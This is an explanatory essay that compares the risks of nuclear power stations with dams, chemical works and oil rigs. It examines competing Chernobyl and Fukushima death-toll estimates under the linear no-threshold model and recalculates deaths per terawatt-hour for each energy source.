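# Nuclear Plants and Other Industrial Hazards: Comparing the Risks and the Case for Special Treatment

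## What is being compared, and how nuclear is treated differently

Nuclear power stations, chemical works, large dams and offshore oil rigs can all kill many people in a single accident. Most countries regulate nuclear stations more strictly than the others. Engineers, economists and philosophers have argued for half a century about whether the stricter rules are justified. In 2026 the British and American governments were rewriting their nuclear rules.

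The dispute is about whether a government should regulate two plants alike if they have the same expected number of deaths, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the deaths it would cause. One plant has small accidents fairly often, and each kills one person. The other will probably never have a serious accident, but could kill a thousand people if it did. Some people hold that a death is equally bad however it happens, so safety money should go wherever it prevents the most deaths. Others think something besides the total matters, whether that is how many people die together, how far anyone can trust the estimated chance, what happens to the land, or whether the neighbours ever agreed to the risk.

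### How a reactor accident harms people

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Its operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and an hour after shutdown it still exceeds 1 per cent. In a large reactor, 1 per cent is about 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. The fuel therefore needs cooling for days after the reactor has stopped, and many of the accidents that worry engineers begin when the pumps, the pipes or the power supply fail.

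Without cooling, the water boils off and the fuel heats up. *Consequence Assessment from Zirconium Fire* (2000), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study of the pools that hold used fuel, describes how the metal tubes around the fuel then oxidise and give off more heat, raising the temperature until radioactive material escapes from the fuel. Used fuel takes a long time to reach that point because its decay heat has faded, but fuel in a reactor that has just shut down can reach it in hours. Engineers use the term "core damage" for overheating that melts or breaks up the fuel in a reactor, whether or not any radioactivity leaves the building.

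Most power reactors stand inside a containment, a sealed shell of steel and concrete that has to fail before radioactivity from a damaged core can harm the public. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactivity got out. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine had no full containment when its power ran out of control in 1986, and the explosion threw fuel into the open air. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut off the power for cooling, three cores melted, and their containments leaked.

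The wind then carries gases and fine particles away from the site. Two substances do much of the harm. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, but caesium-137 takes thirty years, so land can stay off limits for a long time. People receive a dose from the passing cloud, the ground, the air they breathe and what they eat. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) recounts that iodine settled on pasture around Chernobyl and passed into the milk that children drank, and some of them later developed thyroid cancer. The authorities reacted slowly, and a prompt ban on local milk would have prevented much of this. The harm from a release depends on how much escapes and on what people do in the following days.

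Radiation damages cells in the body. A damaged cell may repair itself correctly, die and be replaced, or repair itself wrongly, which can be a first step towards cancer. The NRC's *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences, State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2020) therefore calculates the risk of early death from radiation sickness after a very large dose separately from the risk of death from a cancer that appears years later.

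### Measuring dose, and guessing at small ones

The sievert (Sv) is the unit of radiation dose weighted for harm to health. Most doses are given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. According to the UK government's comparison of doses, *Ionising radiation* (2011), about half the people who received 5,000 mSv would die within a month, and 1,000 mSv causes nausea and a fall in white blood cells. The average person in the UK receives about 2.6 mSv a year, which the government revised down from 2.7 in a September 2026 update to *Ionising radiation*. That average includes medical scans; Dorset County Hospital (2026) puts natural background radiation alone at 2.2 mSv. British law limits the dose from nuclear sites to 1 mSv a year for a member of the public and 20 mSv for a worker.

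Cancer is common and has many causes. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that researchers struggle to separate the effect of radiation from these other causes at doses of a few millisieverts. Regulators therefore rely on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the British prime minister, gives the rate as roughly 0.005 per cent per millisievert. Under LNT, one extra millisievert raises a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer by about 1 in 20,000.

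If a million people each receive 1 mSv, their collective dose, the sum of their individual doses, is 1,000 person-sieverts, and the LNT model predicts 50 cancer deaths. About a quarter of a million of them will die of cancer anyway, so no doctor could identify the 50. Some critics think the model overstates the risk at low doses and that a safe threshold exists. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, still supports LNT as a basis for protecting people. It also warns, as Fingleton notes, against adding up very low doses to predict a number of deaths, though a good part of the predicted toll of a reactor accident can come from that calculation.

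### How other disasters differ

An explosion at a chemical works kills within seconds, mostly close by, and everyone can see where it happened. A toxic gas cloud travels further, takes minutes or hours, and can be hard to see. It can also leave survivors ill for life, as the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India did, so radiation is not the only hazard that causes delayed harm. When a large dam fails, the flood can run for tens of kilometres, and people downstream may have very little warning. The Banqiao failure in China in 1975 killed about 171,000 people, according to the count Our World in Data uses. A blowout on an oil rig kills workers first, eleven of them on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, and then pollutes the sea and coast for months.

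A reactor accident usually unfolds more slowly than any of these, and people nearby often have hours to leave. But its harm can spread far without being seen. Legal Planet's *Nuclear Fears v. Fears From Other Environmental Catastrophes*, a blog post from the first days of the Fukushima accident, argues that the results of a drilling accident like Deepwater Horizon are mostly visible, while radiation can reach distant cities unseen and its effects can stay hidden for many years. The post concedes that oil contamination can also do hidden long-term damage, so the difference is one of degree. It is more useful for explaining public reactions than for measuring danger.

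### Equal totals, unequal spread

Comparisons of nuclear plants with other industrial hazards use three measures of risk. Expected deaths are the probability of each outcome times the number of deaths it would cause, summed over all outcomes. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills at least a given number of people.

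Suppose one of the two plants from the opening question, Plant A, has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. The other, Plant B, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. Each plant has 100,000 people living around it, who share the risk equally.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
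| Yearly chance of killing 100 or more at once | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of no deaths at all in 40 years | about 1.5% | about 99.6% |

The plants are equally dangerous to any single resident. They differ in societal risk, and people in the field have long disagreed about whether that difference should count. The bottom row matters for a more practical reason, which is that only Plant A's record will show roughly how dangerous the plant is. After forty years, Plant A will have killed about four people. Plant B will almost certainly have had no disaster, but that would be nearly as likely if the true chance of one were ten times higher. Its neighbours have to trust a calculation for the 1 in 10,000 figure.

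Even together, the two risk measures leave things out. Suppose the same 0.1 expected deaths a year fell entirely on 1,000 people living beside the plant. Each would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times higher than before, though the total would be unchanged. Vanderheiden (2011), in *Confronting risks*, objects that standard risk assessment reduces everything to an expected sum and so ignores who bears the risk, who gains from it and who had a say. This objection applies equally to coal plants and dams, so it could justify special rules for nuclear only if reactors distributed or imposed risk in some worse way than their rivals.

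### What special treatment consists of

Britain makes a convenient example, because Fingleton set out most of its rules in one place.

- Nuclear sites have their own regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employs more than 600 people and recovers about 95 per cent of its costs from the companies it oversees. The Health and Safety Executive covers workplaces in general, chemical works included.
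- Nobody may build a reactor, let alone run one, until ONR has granted a site licence, which comes with 36 standing conditions. Other high-hazard sites also need a regulator to accept their safety case before they operate, so the licence is a stricter version of a general practice. The government must separately decide that the benefits of any new type of radiation use outweigh the harm to health.
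- ONR assesses plants against nine numerical targets. For people living off the site, its inspectors stop pressing for improvements to normal operation only below 0.02 mSv a year, less than a hundredth of the average British dose. Fingleton found that the dose targets were lower than those of many other countries, and lower than those for medical uses of radiation in Britain.
- Staying within the legal dose limit is not enough. Operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Every British employer has a similar duty to reduce risk, but regulators enforce it at nuclear sites down to doses that would attract no attention elsewhere. The NRC (2026) has proposed dropping ALARA in the United States while keeping the dose limits; its draft also keeps LNT, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.
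- Regulations require emergency planning zones around nuclear sites, and a policy on population density restricts where developers may put new reactors. Large chemical sites need off-site emergency plans as well.
- Separate laws govern compensation after a nuclear accident, and they commonly cap what the operator owes.

Companies also apply nuclear standards out of habit, beyond what the law requires. Fingleton describes companies applying them to cranes, high-voltage cables and ordinary chemicals just because they are inside a nuclear site's fence, even where a failure could not affect the reactor.

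Most of these rules cost the industry money, but the cap on liability protects it. Vanderheiden called the American limits "possibly unjustified" and argued that nuclear power could not compete with cheap fossil fuels without these limits, large subsidies and somewhere to put the waste. Anyone who wants governments to treat nuclear plants like other industrial plants should, to be consistent, want to remove both the cap and the extra inspections, though few people on either side of the debate make this argument.

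### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about nuclear safety often confuse three separate questions: whether nuclear power is more dangerous than the alternatives, whether governments regulate it more strictly, and whether they should.

How dangerous a power source appears depends on what its deaths are divided by. Our World in Data imagines a European town of 150,000 people that gets all its electricity from one source. Coal would cause about 25 early deaths there every year, mostly through air pollution. Nuclear power would cause one death every 33 years, assuming that Chernobyl killed 433 people and Fukushima 2,314. These figures measure average harm per unit of electricity, not how bad the worst accident at one plant could be, which is generally what people who fear reactors have in mind.

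There is less dispute that nuclear is strictly regulated, though other industries are too. Legal Planet cites the journalist William Saletan, who complains that governments regulate oil drilling far less rigorously than nuclear and that nobody seriously proposed abandoning oil after Deepwater Horizon. Fingleton counts aviation, oil and gas, and pharmaceuticals as heavily regulated industries that could also cause large-scale harm, but argues that, unlike nuclear, they still bring new products to market quickly.

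Neither answer settles what the rules ought to be. A low death toll does not prove that the rules are too strict, since strict rules may be what kept it low. Proving that would require showing that a particular rule could be relaxed and cause few or no deaths. Strict rules do not prove that the danger is great either, because governments also respond to fear. Fingleton accepts that reactor accidents, though unlikely, could do enough damage to raise concerns that regulation must address, but he also finds some of the targets "disproportionate to the actual risk". The two views are consistent, because the first supports having special rules and the second objects to how strict some of them are. His brief was to speed up nuclear building, and he took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

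The British government accepted his diagnosis in March 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), and told the UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would review the framework regulators use to decide how much risk is tolerable. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the think tank Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations. The definitions of risk were among the items more than 90 days overdue.

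## Counting the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima

Published death tolls for the Chernobyl accident run from under 50 to more than 250,000. There is little dispute about the few deaths that doctors have traced to radiation. Nearly all of the difference comes from deaths from cancers whose cause nobody can trace. Any estimate of those deaths depends on how many people it covers, what doses they received and how dangerous a small dose is.

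### Why most of the toll is a calculation

If an accident gave each of a million people 10 mSv, ten times the dose in the earlier example, their collective dose would be 10,000 person-sieverts, and at 5 per cent per sievert LNT would predict 500 deaths. About 250,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and that number would typically vary by about 400 in either direction by chance, so another 500 deaths would be hard to detect. A slight difference in smoking between these people and their neighbours would hide the effect completely.

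If 100,000 people received the same collective dose, at 100 mSv each, LNT would still predict 500 deaths, in addition to about 25,000 ordinary ones. Chance variation in the ordinary deaths would be only about 140, so a careful study might detect the extra 500, which it could not do when the dose was spread over more people.

Radiation sickness is easier to trace to radiation than cancer is. According to *Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2008), a review by the United Nations committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR), a large enough dose, usually a sievert or more in a short time, is certain to cause radiation sickness, and few other causes produce the same symptoms and blood changes. For cancer, statisticians can only compare the number of cases in a population with the number expected without the radiation.

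### The deaths that people could trace

At Chernobyl, 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome (radiation sickness). It killed 28 of them within four months, and radiation burns to the skin contributed to at least 19 of those deaths. Two other workers died of injuries unrelated to radiation. No one in the general public developed the syndrome. Another 19 of the 134 died between 1987 and 2006, from causes that included tuberculosis, cirrhosis and heart attacks. Five of these later deaths were from cancer, and radiation may have caused some of those cancers.

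The other traceable victims were children who drank milk containing iodine-131 in 1986. Thyroid cancer is so rare in young children, at two to four cases per million a year, that an increase shows up quickly. In Belarus the rate among under-tens rose steeply in the early 1990s, then fell once that age group consisted of children born after the accident. By 2005 Belarus, Ukraine and the four worst-affected regions of Russia had registered 6,848 cases, including 15 patients who had died, among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident.

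The number of cases has grown since then and become harder to interpret. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) puts the total for 1991 to 2015 at nearly 20,000. But by 2015 those exposed as children were in their thirties and forties, when thyroid cancer is more common, and doctors were looking for it with better equipment. UNSCEAR estimates that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases, with a possible range of 7 to 50 per cent. The share depends heavily on age at exposure. In one Russian study that UNSCEAR reviewed, radiation accounted for 60 per cent of the cases among people who had been under five in 1986, but less than 3 per cent among those who had been 10 to 17. *Thyroid Cancer after Chornobyl*, from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, compares districts across the whole of Ukraine and also finds that radiation explains only part of the differences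 in incidence.

Our World in Data takes a quarter of the registered thyroid cancer cases, about 4,800, and assumes that between 2 and 8 per cent of these patients will eventually die of the disease, which gives between 96 and 385 deaths. Its total of 433 deaths for Chernobyl is the sum of the 30 early deaths, all 19 later deaths among survivors of radiation sickness, and 384 deaths from thyroid cancer. The total includes no deaths from other cancers in the general population.

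The evidence that the accident caused other cancers is weak. Some studies suggest an increase in leukaemia among the hundreds of thousands of workers who cleaned up the site, but UNSCEAR called the evidence "far from conclusive". It found no increase in other solid cancers that it could attribute to the accident, but it calculated that public doses were too low for studies to have detected one.

### The projections, and what each one covers

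The most quoted projection comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), the press release for the Forum's report, opens by stating that up to 4,000 people could eventually die. The figure covers only the roughly 600,000 people with the highest doses: 200,000 workers from 1986 and 1987, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. About 2,200 of the deaths would be among the workers.

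The Forum's health experts projected about 5,000 more deaths among another 5 million people who lived on less contaminated land. The World Health Organization (WHO) published the combined figure of up to 9,000 the following year, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. A critic in openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* called the opening claim of the 2005 release untrue. The complaint was fair, since the headline left out more than half of the Forum's own total.

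*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018), which summarizes work they first published in 2006, extends the count to 570 million people in 40 European countries. Over twenty years, these people received an average of 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl and about 20 mSv from natural background radiation. The model predicts about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. Over the same period, Europeans will develop several hundred million cancers from other causes.

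Critics of nuclear power have generally counted deaths worldwide. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, included the clean-up workers and people outside Europe and estimated about 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000. Fairlie and Sumner, in *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (2006), predicted 30,000 to 60,000. Pflugbeil (2006) calculated 264,660 by applying a high risk factor to an early Soviet estimate of the dose.

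| Estimate | People covered | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths per sievert | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, headline | 600,000 with the highest doses | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Chernobyl Forum, full | 6 million, including the group above | 84,000 | 11% | 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 570 million in Europe | 285,000 | about 6% | 16,000 |
| Gronlund | the world | 465,000 | 5.7% | 27,000 |
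| TORCH | the world | 600,000 | 5–10% | 30,000–60,000 |
| Pflugbeil | 75 million in the western Soviet Union | 2.4 million | 11% | 265,000 |

For the two Forum figures and the European one, the collective dose here is the population multiplied by the average dose, and the risk is the number of deaths divided by the collective dose. The European risk of 6 per cent is approximate because the average dose of 0.5 mSv is rounded.

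The assumed risk per sievert falls by almost half between the estimates of 4,000 and 16,000 deaths, so the difference of 12,000 is not a count of deaths spread thinly across Europe. At Gronlund's risk of 5.7 per cent per sievert, the two Forum figures would be about 2,300 and 4,800. Much of the difference in assumed risk seems to come from how the modellers treated doses received slowly. The US National Academy of Sciences model that Cardis and colleagues and Gronlund used adjusts the risk downwards for low doses and low dose rates. A coefficient of 10 or 11 per cent is closer to what the atomic-bomb survivors' data give without that adjustment.

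The dose estimates matter at least as much. TORCH's 600,000 person-sieverts matches UNSCEAR's figures from the 1980s and 1990s. Gronlund shows that by 2008 UNSCEAR had lowered its lifetime estimate from 226,000 to 156,000 person-sieverts for the Soviet Union and from 330,000 to 163,000 for the rest of Europe. Combining Gronlund's more recent dose with TORCH's range of coefficients gives 23,000 to 47,000 deaths.

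Pflugbeil's total is much less credible. Nearly nine-tenths of the Soviet dose estimate it uses comes from caesium-contaminated food that people in one region of Ukraine and Belarus would eat over seventy years. But the authorities took a lot of contaminated food off the market, gave livestock clean fodder and treated the pasture. UNSCEAR found that early assessments, which made cautious assumptions about such measures, generally overestimated doses. Its later figure for Belarus, Ukraine and the affected parts of Russia is about a fifteenth of the Soviet estimate.

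Some high estimates of the death toll are not based on radiation doses. According to the Associated Press article *WHO Says 9,300 Likely to Die from Chernobyl Effects*, Greenpeace put the toll at more than 90,000 and also cited population statistics that implied 60,000 additional deaths in Russia over fifteen years. Death rates did rise in the region, but the Soviet Union collapsed in the middle of those years. Cardis and colleagues also found that deaths from causes other than cancer rose along with cancer deaths in Belarus and Ukraine, a pattern that radiation would not be expected to produce. A 2009 book by Yablokov and two colleagues estimated well over 200,000 cancer deaths. Gronlund did not rely on it because she could not determine how they had compiled their material, some of which they admitted did not meet Western scientific standards.

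UNSCEAR refused to project the number of deaths among people who received low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions". It did not say that it expects no deaths, though its refusal is sometimes read that way.

### Fukushima and the evacuation deaths

The official death toll from radiation at Fukushima is one, a worker whose lung cancer the Japanese government attributed to the accident in 2018. Doctors cannot tell what caused a particular lung cancer, so this was an administrative judgement more than a medical finding. In its 2013 report, UNSCEAR described doses to the public as "generally low or very low" and expected no discernible increase in illness from radiation. Our World in Data notes that the committee reached the same conclusion in several reports. "No discernible increase" means that there may still be extra cancers, but too few to detect statistically, like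 the 500 in the worked example.

The evacuation killed far more people. More than 160,000 left the area within a few weeks, some on official orders and others out of fear. Frail people lost their places in care homes, medical services broke down, and many families spent months in crowded gyms and schools. In 2012 the Japanese government attributed 573 deaths to the physical and mental stress, and by September 2020 the count had reached 2,313. An earthquake and a tsunami had just struck the region, so some of these people might have died even if the reactors had been unharmed.

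Whether to attribute the evacuation deaths to the accident or to the response depends on the purpose of the count. Someone choosing between a reactor and a gas plant wants to know how many people would still be alive if the reactor had never been built, so their count should include these deaths. Officials ordered people out while the accident was still unfolding and could not know how much radioactivity would escape. Another government in the same position would probably do something similar, so evacuation is a foreseeable result of a serious reactor accident.

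For a regulator trying to prevent similar deaths, it matters that better plans for moving hospital patients, or a smaller evacuation, might have avoided many of the 2,313 deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation without any change to the reactors. But it would be wrong to blame bad decisions for all the deaths, because the evacuation also spared people some radiation, and nobody has a good estimate of how many would have died had everyone stayed. The total should include evacuation deaths but list them separately. The same should apply to deaths in evacuations from chemical works and dams.

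Comparisons of the two nuclear accidents usually break this rule. The authorities moved about 350,000 people after Chernobyl, and the Chernobyl Forum described relocation as a "deeply traumatic experience". Yet none of the estimates in the table includes deaths from relocation. Our World in Data's totals make Fukushima look five times as deadly as Chernobyl, 2,314 against 433, largely because they include deaths from the stress of evacuation only for Fukushima.

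### Do small doses kill?

Most of the projected deaths depend on LNT being roughly right at doses of a few millisieverts (mSv) or less. The risk estimates that regulators use come mainly from studies of about 80,000 survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which began five years after the bombings. UNSCEAR considers the evidence of extra cancers reasonable above about 100 mSv, but it wrote in 2008 that no study of adults had produced conclusive evidence either way at much smaller doses.

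The survivors also received their doses in less than a second. Someone living on slightly contaminated land receives a dose over decades, which gives cells time to repair damage. Studies of nuclear workers are more useful here because the workers' doses build up over a career.

One of them, INWORKS, covers about 300,000 workers in the United States, Britain and France. *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), an article by Fairlie reposted on nuclear-news, reports that the risk per unit of dose in INWORKS was somewhat higher than among the bomb survivors, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Fairlie is a critic of the official estimates, but the finding counts against the view that slow doses are much safer, and it weakens the case for the lower coefficients in the table.

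The American Million Person Study is larger still and will eventually include about a million workers and military veterans. Fairlie summarises early results from some 600,000 of them, which show a risk of leukaemia, some evidence of an increase in solid cancers as a whole, and only a low risk of lung cancer. As of September 2026 the researchers had not published overall risk figures. Fairlie says the nuclear workers mostly received about 300 milligrays over their careers, equal to 300 mSv for gamma rays. A worker would need to receive 10 mSv a year, half the British legal limit, for thirty years to reach that total, so the figure probably describes the more heavily exposed workers. Researchers can use doses of that size to test whether slow exposure is harmful, but not to establish the effect of 1 mSv.

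UNSCEAR describes a study of Chernobyl clean-up workers that provides some evidence on thyroid cancer at lower doses. The study compared 107 workers who had the disease with 423 who did not. The median thyroid dose was 69 milligrays, and the risk rose with dose, by an estimated 38 per cent at 100 milligrays. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 10 to 109 per cent, and faulty memories of who had worked where may have distorted the result.

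Supporters of a threshold reply that the official model lacks evidence at low doses. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, argued in a November 2026 position statement that clear evidence of harm exists only above about 100 mSv. It pointed out that natural doses in some places reach many tens of mSv a year, and asked regulators to set a cut-off below which they would require nothing more. Our World in Data draws a similar conclusion from Ukraine, where cancer rates were no higher near Chernobyl than further away.

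LNT predicts the same lack of evidence that these arguments rely on. At 5 per cent per sievert, and with perfect knowledge of the normal cancer rate, researchers would need about 30,000 people with 100 mSv each before the extra deaths were twice the size of ordinary chance variation. They would need 3 million people at 10 mSv and 300 million at 1 mSv. In the most contaminated regions of Belarus and Russia, the average dose over twenty years was about 10 mSv, which under LNT would raise the cancer death rate by about a fifth of one per cent. A study that finds no pattern around Chernobyl is therefore consistent with both LNT and a threshold.

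Background radiation also complicates the idea of a threshold. At 3 mSv a year, people accumulate 100 mSv by their mid-thirties, and any dose from an accident adds to what they have already received. If a 100 mSv threshold applied to lifetime dose, most adults would already have passed it. A threshold for the dose rate is more plausible, and could exist if cells can repair slow damage as it occurs.

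Small doses could also be more harmful than a straight line suggests, as TORCH points out. The National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the evidence and chose the straight line with no threshold (LNT). The NRC kept LNT in its 2026 proposal because it saw no alternative with enough scientific support, as Zhang reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026).

LNT may be a good basis for setting dose limits but a poor one for estimating deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against adding up very small doses for this reason, and UNSCEAR agrees. If LNT proves too pessimistic, limits based on it will have given people more protection than they needed, but a death toll is a claim about what happened, and a cautious assumption does not make it more accurate.

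The estimated death toll in Europe outside Belarus, Ukraine and Russia depends heavily on whether there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm. The 500 million people there received an average of 0.3 mSv each between 1986 and 2005, as much as they get from natural background radiation in six or seven weeks. Their collective dose was still 130,000 person-sieverts, which implies about 6,500 deaths under LNT. If there is a threshold at even a few millisieverts, the estimate falls to almost zero. The Commission's warning is a good reason to give a range that starts near zero for these people, but quoting only zero would misuse it.

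### Which tolls to use

A fair comparison with other hazards needs at least three figures for Chernobyl. The lowest is about 430 deaths, if small doses cause no deaths except from thyroid cancer. LNT with modern dose estimates gives 16,000 to 27,000, depending mainly on whether the count covers only Europe or also includes the clean-up workers and the rest of the world. A reasonable upper limit is about 60,000, which is the top of TORCH's range and close to the top of Gronlund's. The familiar figures of 4,000 and 9,000 are projections for only part of the exposed population, so they should not be used as totals. The estimates above 200,000 rely on doses that later measurements contradict or on sources that outsiders cannot check.

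The death toll from Fukushima is one from radiation, or about 2,300 including deaths from the evacuation. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model would add some cancers, too few to detect. The combined toll of the two accidents, including future deaths, is about 2,700 on the lowest assumptions, 18,000 to 29,000 on the LNT estimates and about 62,000 at the upper limit. Comparisons with coal should include the LNT estimates, because most of the deaths that researchers attribute to coal are also calculated, using models of how air pollution affects large populations, and few appear on death certificates.

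## Deaths per unit of electricity, per plant and per year

On the lowest assumptions, Chernobyl and Fukushima killed about 2,700 people between them, while hydropower accidents have killed about 176,000 since 1965. Comparing the safety of energy sources requires dividing deaths by the amount of electricity produced, because a source that supplies half the world's electricity will kill more people than an equally safe one that supplies a tenth. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A one-gigawatt reactor would produce 8.76 TWh, or one gigawatt-year, if it ran all year.

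The ranking also depends on which harm the analyst counts. In *Balancing safety with sustainability*, Sovacool, Andersen and colleagues (2016) collected records of 686 accidents at low-carbon energy facilities between 1950 and 2014, most of which killed nobody. Wind power accounted for nearly half of the accidents, hydropower for 97 per cent of the 182,794 deaths, and nuclear power for 91 per cent of the $265 billion in property damage.

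Deaths per terawatt-hour is the right measure for a government deciding how to generate more electricity. The number of deaths per plant per year is more useful to people who live near a power station, and it also allows a rough comparison with factories that generate no electricity.

### Where the usual figures come from

Our World in Data publishes the most familiar set of death rates. Its fossil-fuel rates come from *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), and its wind and solar rates come from Sovacool and colleagues. It calculated the hydropower and nuclear rates itself.

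| Source | Deaths per TWh | Who estimated the rate | What the data cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Markandya and Wilkinson | European plants, before 2007 |
| Oil | 18.4 | Markandya and Wilkinson | European plants, before 2007 |
| Gas | 2.8 | Markandya and Wilkinson | European plants, before 2007 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Our World in Data | Accidents worldwide, 1965–2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Sovacool and colleagues | Accidents, 1990–2013 |
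| Nuclear | 0.03 | Our World in Data | Chernobyl and Fukushima, divided by world output in 1965–2021 |
| Solar | 0.02 | Sovacool and colleagues | Accidents, 1990–2013 |

The fossil-fuel rates date from at least 2008, when *Health, Economy, and Environment* (Gohlke, Hrynkow and Portier) printed the same numbers and credited them to the 2005 edition of ExternE, a European Commission project on the hidden costs of energy. Nearly all the deaths are calculated from estimates of how much pollution a plant emits, where the wind takes it, and how far it raises the death rate among the people who breathe it. Long-term exposure accounts for 88 to 99 per cent of the deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Hypothetical number of deaths from energy production*.

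European plants have fairly strict pollution controls, so the world's average death rate is probably higher. If the European rates held everywhere, fossil-fuel electricity would have killed about 280,000 people in 2021. More recent research on air pollution implies between 1.1 and 2.55 million deaths a year, and Our World in Data concludes that the true rates could be four to nine times those in the table. This rough calculation assigns 12 per cent of one team's estimate of all air-pollution deaths to power stations, then scales the result up to match a second team's higher total for the upper figure.

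The best direct evidence comes from the United States. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) modelled where the sulphur pollution from 480 coal-fired generating units went and compared it with the death records of Americans aged 65 and over. The study attributed 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to this pollution. These deaths averaged more than 43,000 a year up to 2007 and fell to 1,600 by 2020. American coal plants generated roughly 2,000 TWh a year in the earlier period and a little under 800 TWh in 2020, so the rate fell from about 22 deaths per TWh to about 2.

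The earlier rate is close to the European one. The later rate depends heavily on filters and on which plants were still open. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, deaths fell from 640 a year to 80 after the owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Two per TWh is probably too low for 2020, because the study left out everyone under 65 and its model may exaggerate the fall in exposure. Henneman and colleagues found coal particles about twice as dangerous as fine particles in general. With the standard risk estimates for fine particles, they would have counted only 200,000 to 240,000 deaths.

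The nuclear rate in the table covers only two accidents. It leaves out the deaths of uranium miners and other workers, which Markandya and Wilkinson put at 0.022 per TWh. Adding them brings the nuclear rate to 0.05, slightly above wind. The wind and solar rates do include worker deaths, such as those from falls from roofs, helicopter collisions with turbines, and a water tank accident at a solar factory. Sovacool and colleagues searched only for reports in English or in translation, so they must have missed some accidents. Our World in Data warns against drawing conclusions from the order of the three lowest rates.

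A later revision of Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2017) put nuclear power's rate at 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour, counting 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, 574 from Fukushima and an allowance for deaths among workers. The present figure is less than half of that, mainly because it counts only 433 deaths from Chernobyl.

### Hydropower and nuclear power recalculated

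The hydropower rate depends almost entirely on the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975. Our World in Data uses a toll of 171,000. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre that keeps a large database of energy accidents, counts only immediate deaths and gives 26,000 for Banqiao and the neighbouring Shimantan dam. Historians usually attribute the gap to disease and hunger after the flood. Chernobyl's death toll similarly depends on whether later deaths are included.

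For nuclear power, the table below uses the three combined tolls for Chernobyl and Fukushima from the previous section. The middle one assumes LNT.

| Case | Deaths | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower, 171,000 deaths at Banqiao | 176,000 | 1.3 |
| Hydropower, 26,000 deaths at Banqiao | 31,000 | 0.22 |
| Hydropower without Banqiao | 5,000 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear, lowest toll | 2,700 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, LNT | 18,000–29,000 | 0.19–0.30 |
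| Nuclear, upper limit | 62,000 | 0.64 |

Coal and oil have far higher death rates than the other sources in every case, and gas has a higher rate than nuclear power. Even Pflugbeil's implausible figure of 265,000 deaths for Chernobyl would only raise nuclear power's rate to that of gas. Hydropower's rate can be higher or lower than nuclear power's.

Nuclear power is as safe as wind and solar only under the lowest estimate of its death toll. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, its death rate is at least four times that of wind. The LNT rate is the fairer one to compare with coal's calculated deaths, and by that rate nuclear power is about 80 to 130 times safer than coal. Under the lowest estimate, it would be nearly 900 times safer.

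A death rate can depend more on the amount of electricity the deaths are divided by than on the death toll used. *Final report on quantification of risk indicators for sustainability assessment* (Burgherr, Hirschberg and Cazzoli, 2008) divided a Chernobyl toll of 9,000 to 33,000 by only the nuclear electricity generated outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The result was 13.9 to 51.2 deaths per gigawatt-year, or 1.6 to 5.8 per TWh. The top of that range makes nuclear power look twice as deadly as gas. Dividing the same deaths by the world's nuclear output up to 2021 gives a rate about 17 times lower.

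The higher rate fairly describes the Soviet nuclear programme and its neighbours up to 2005. As Burgherr and colleagues point out, it is a poor guide to the risk of a reactor in France or Britain because Western plants use other designs. Anyone who excludes Chernobyl for that reason should also exclude Banqiao when judging the risk of a dam in Norway.

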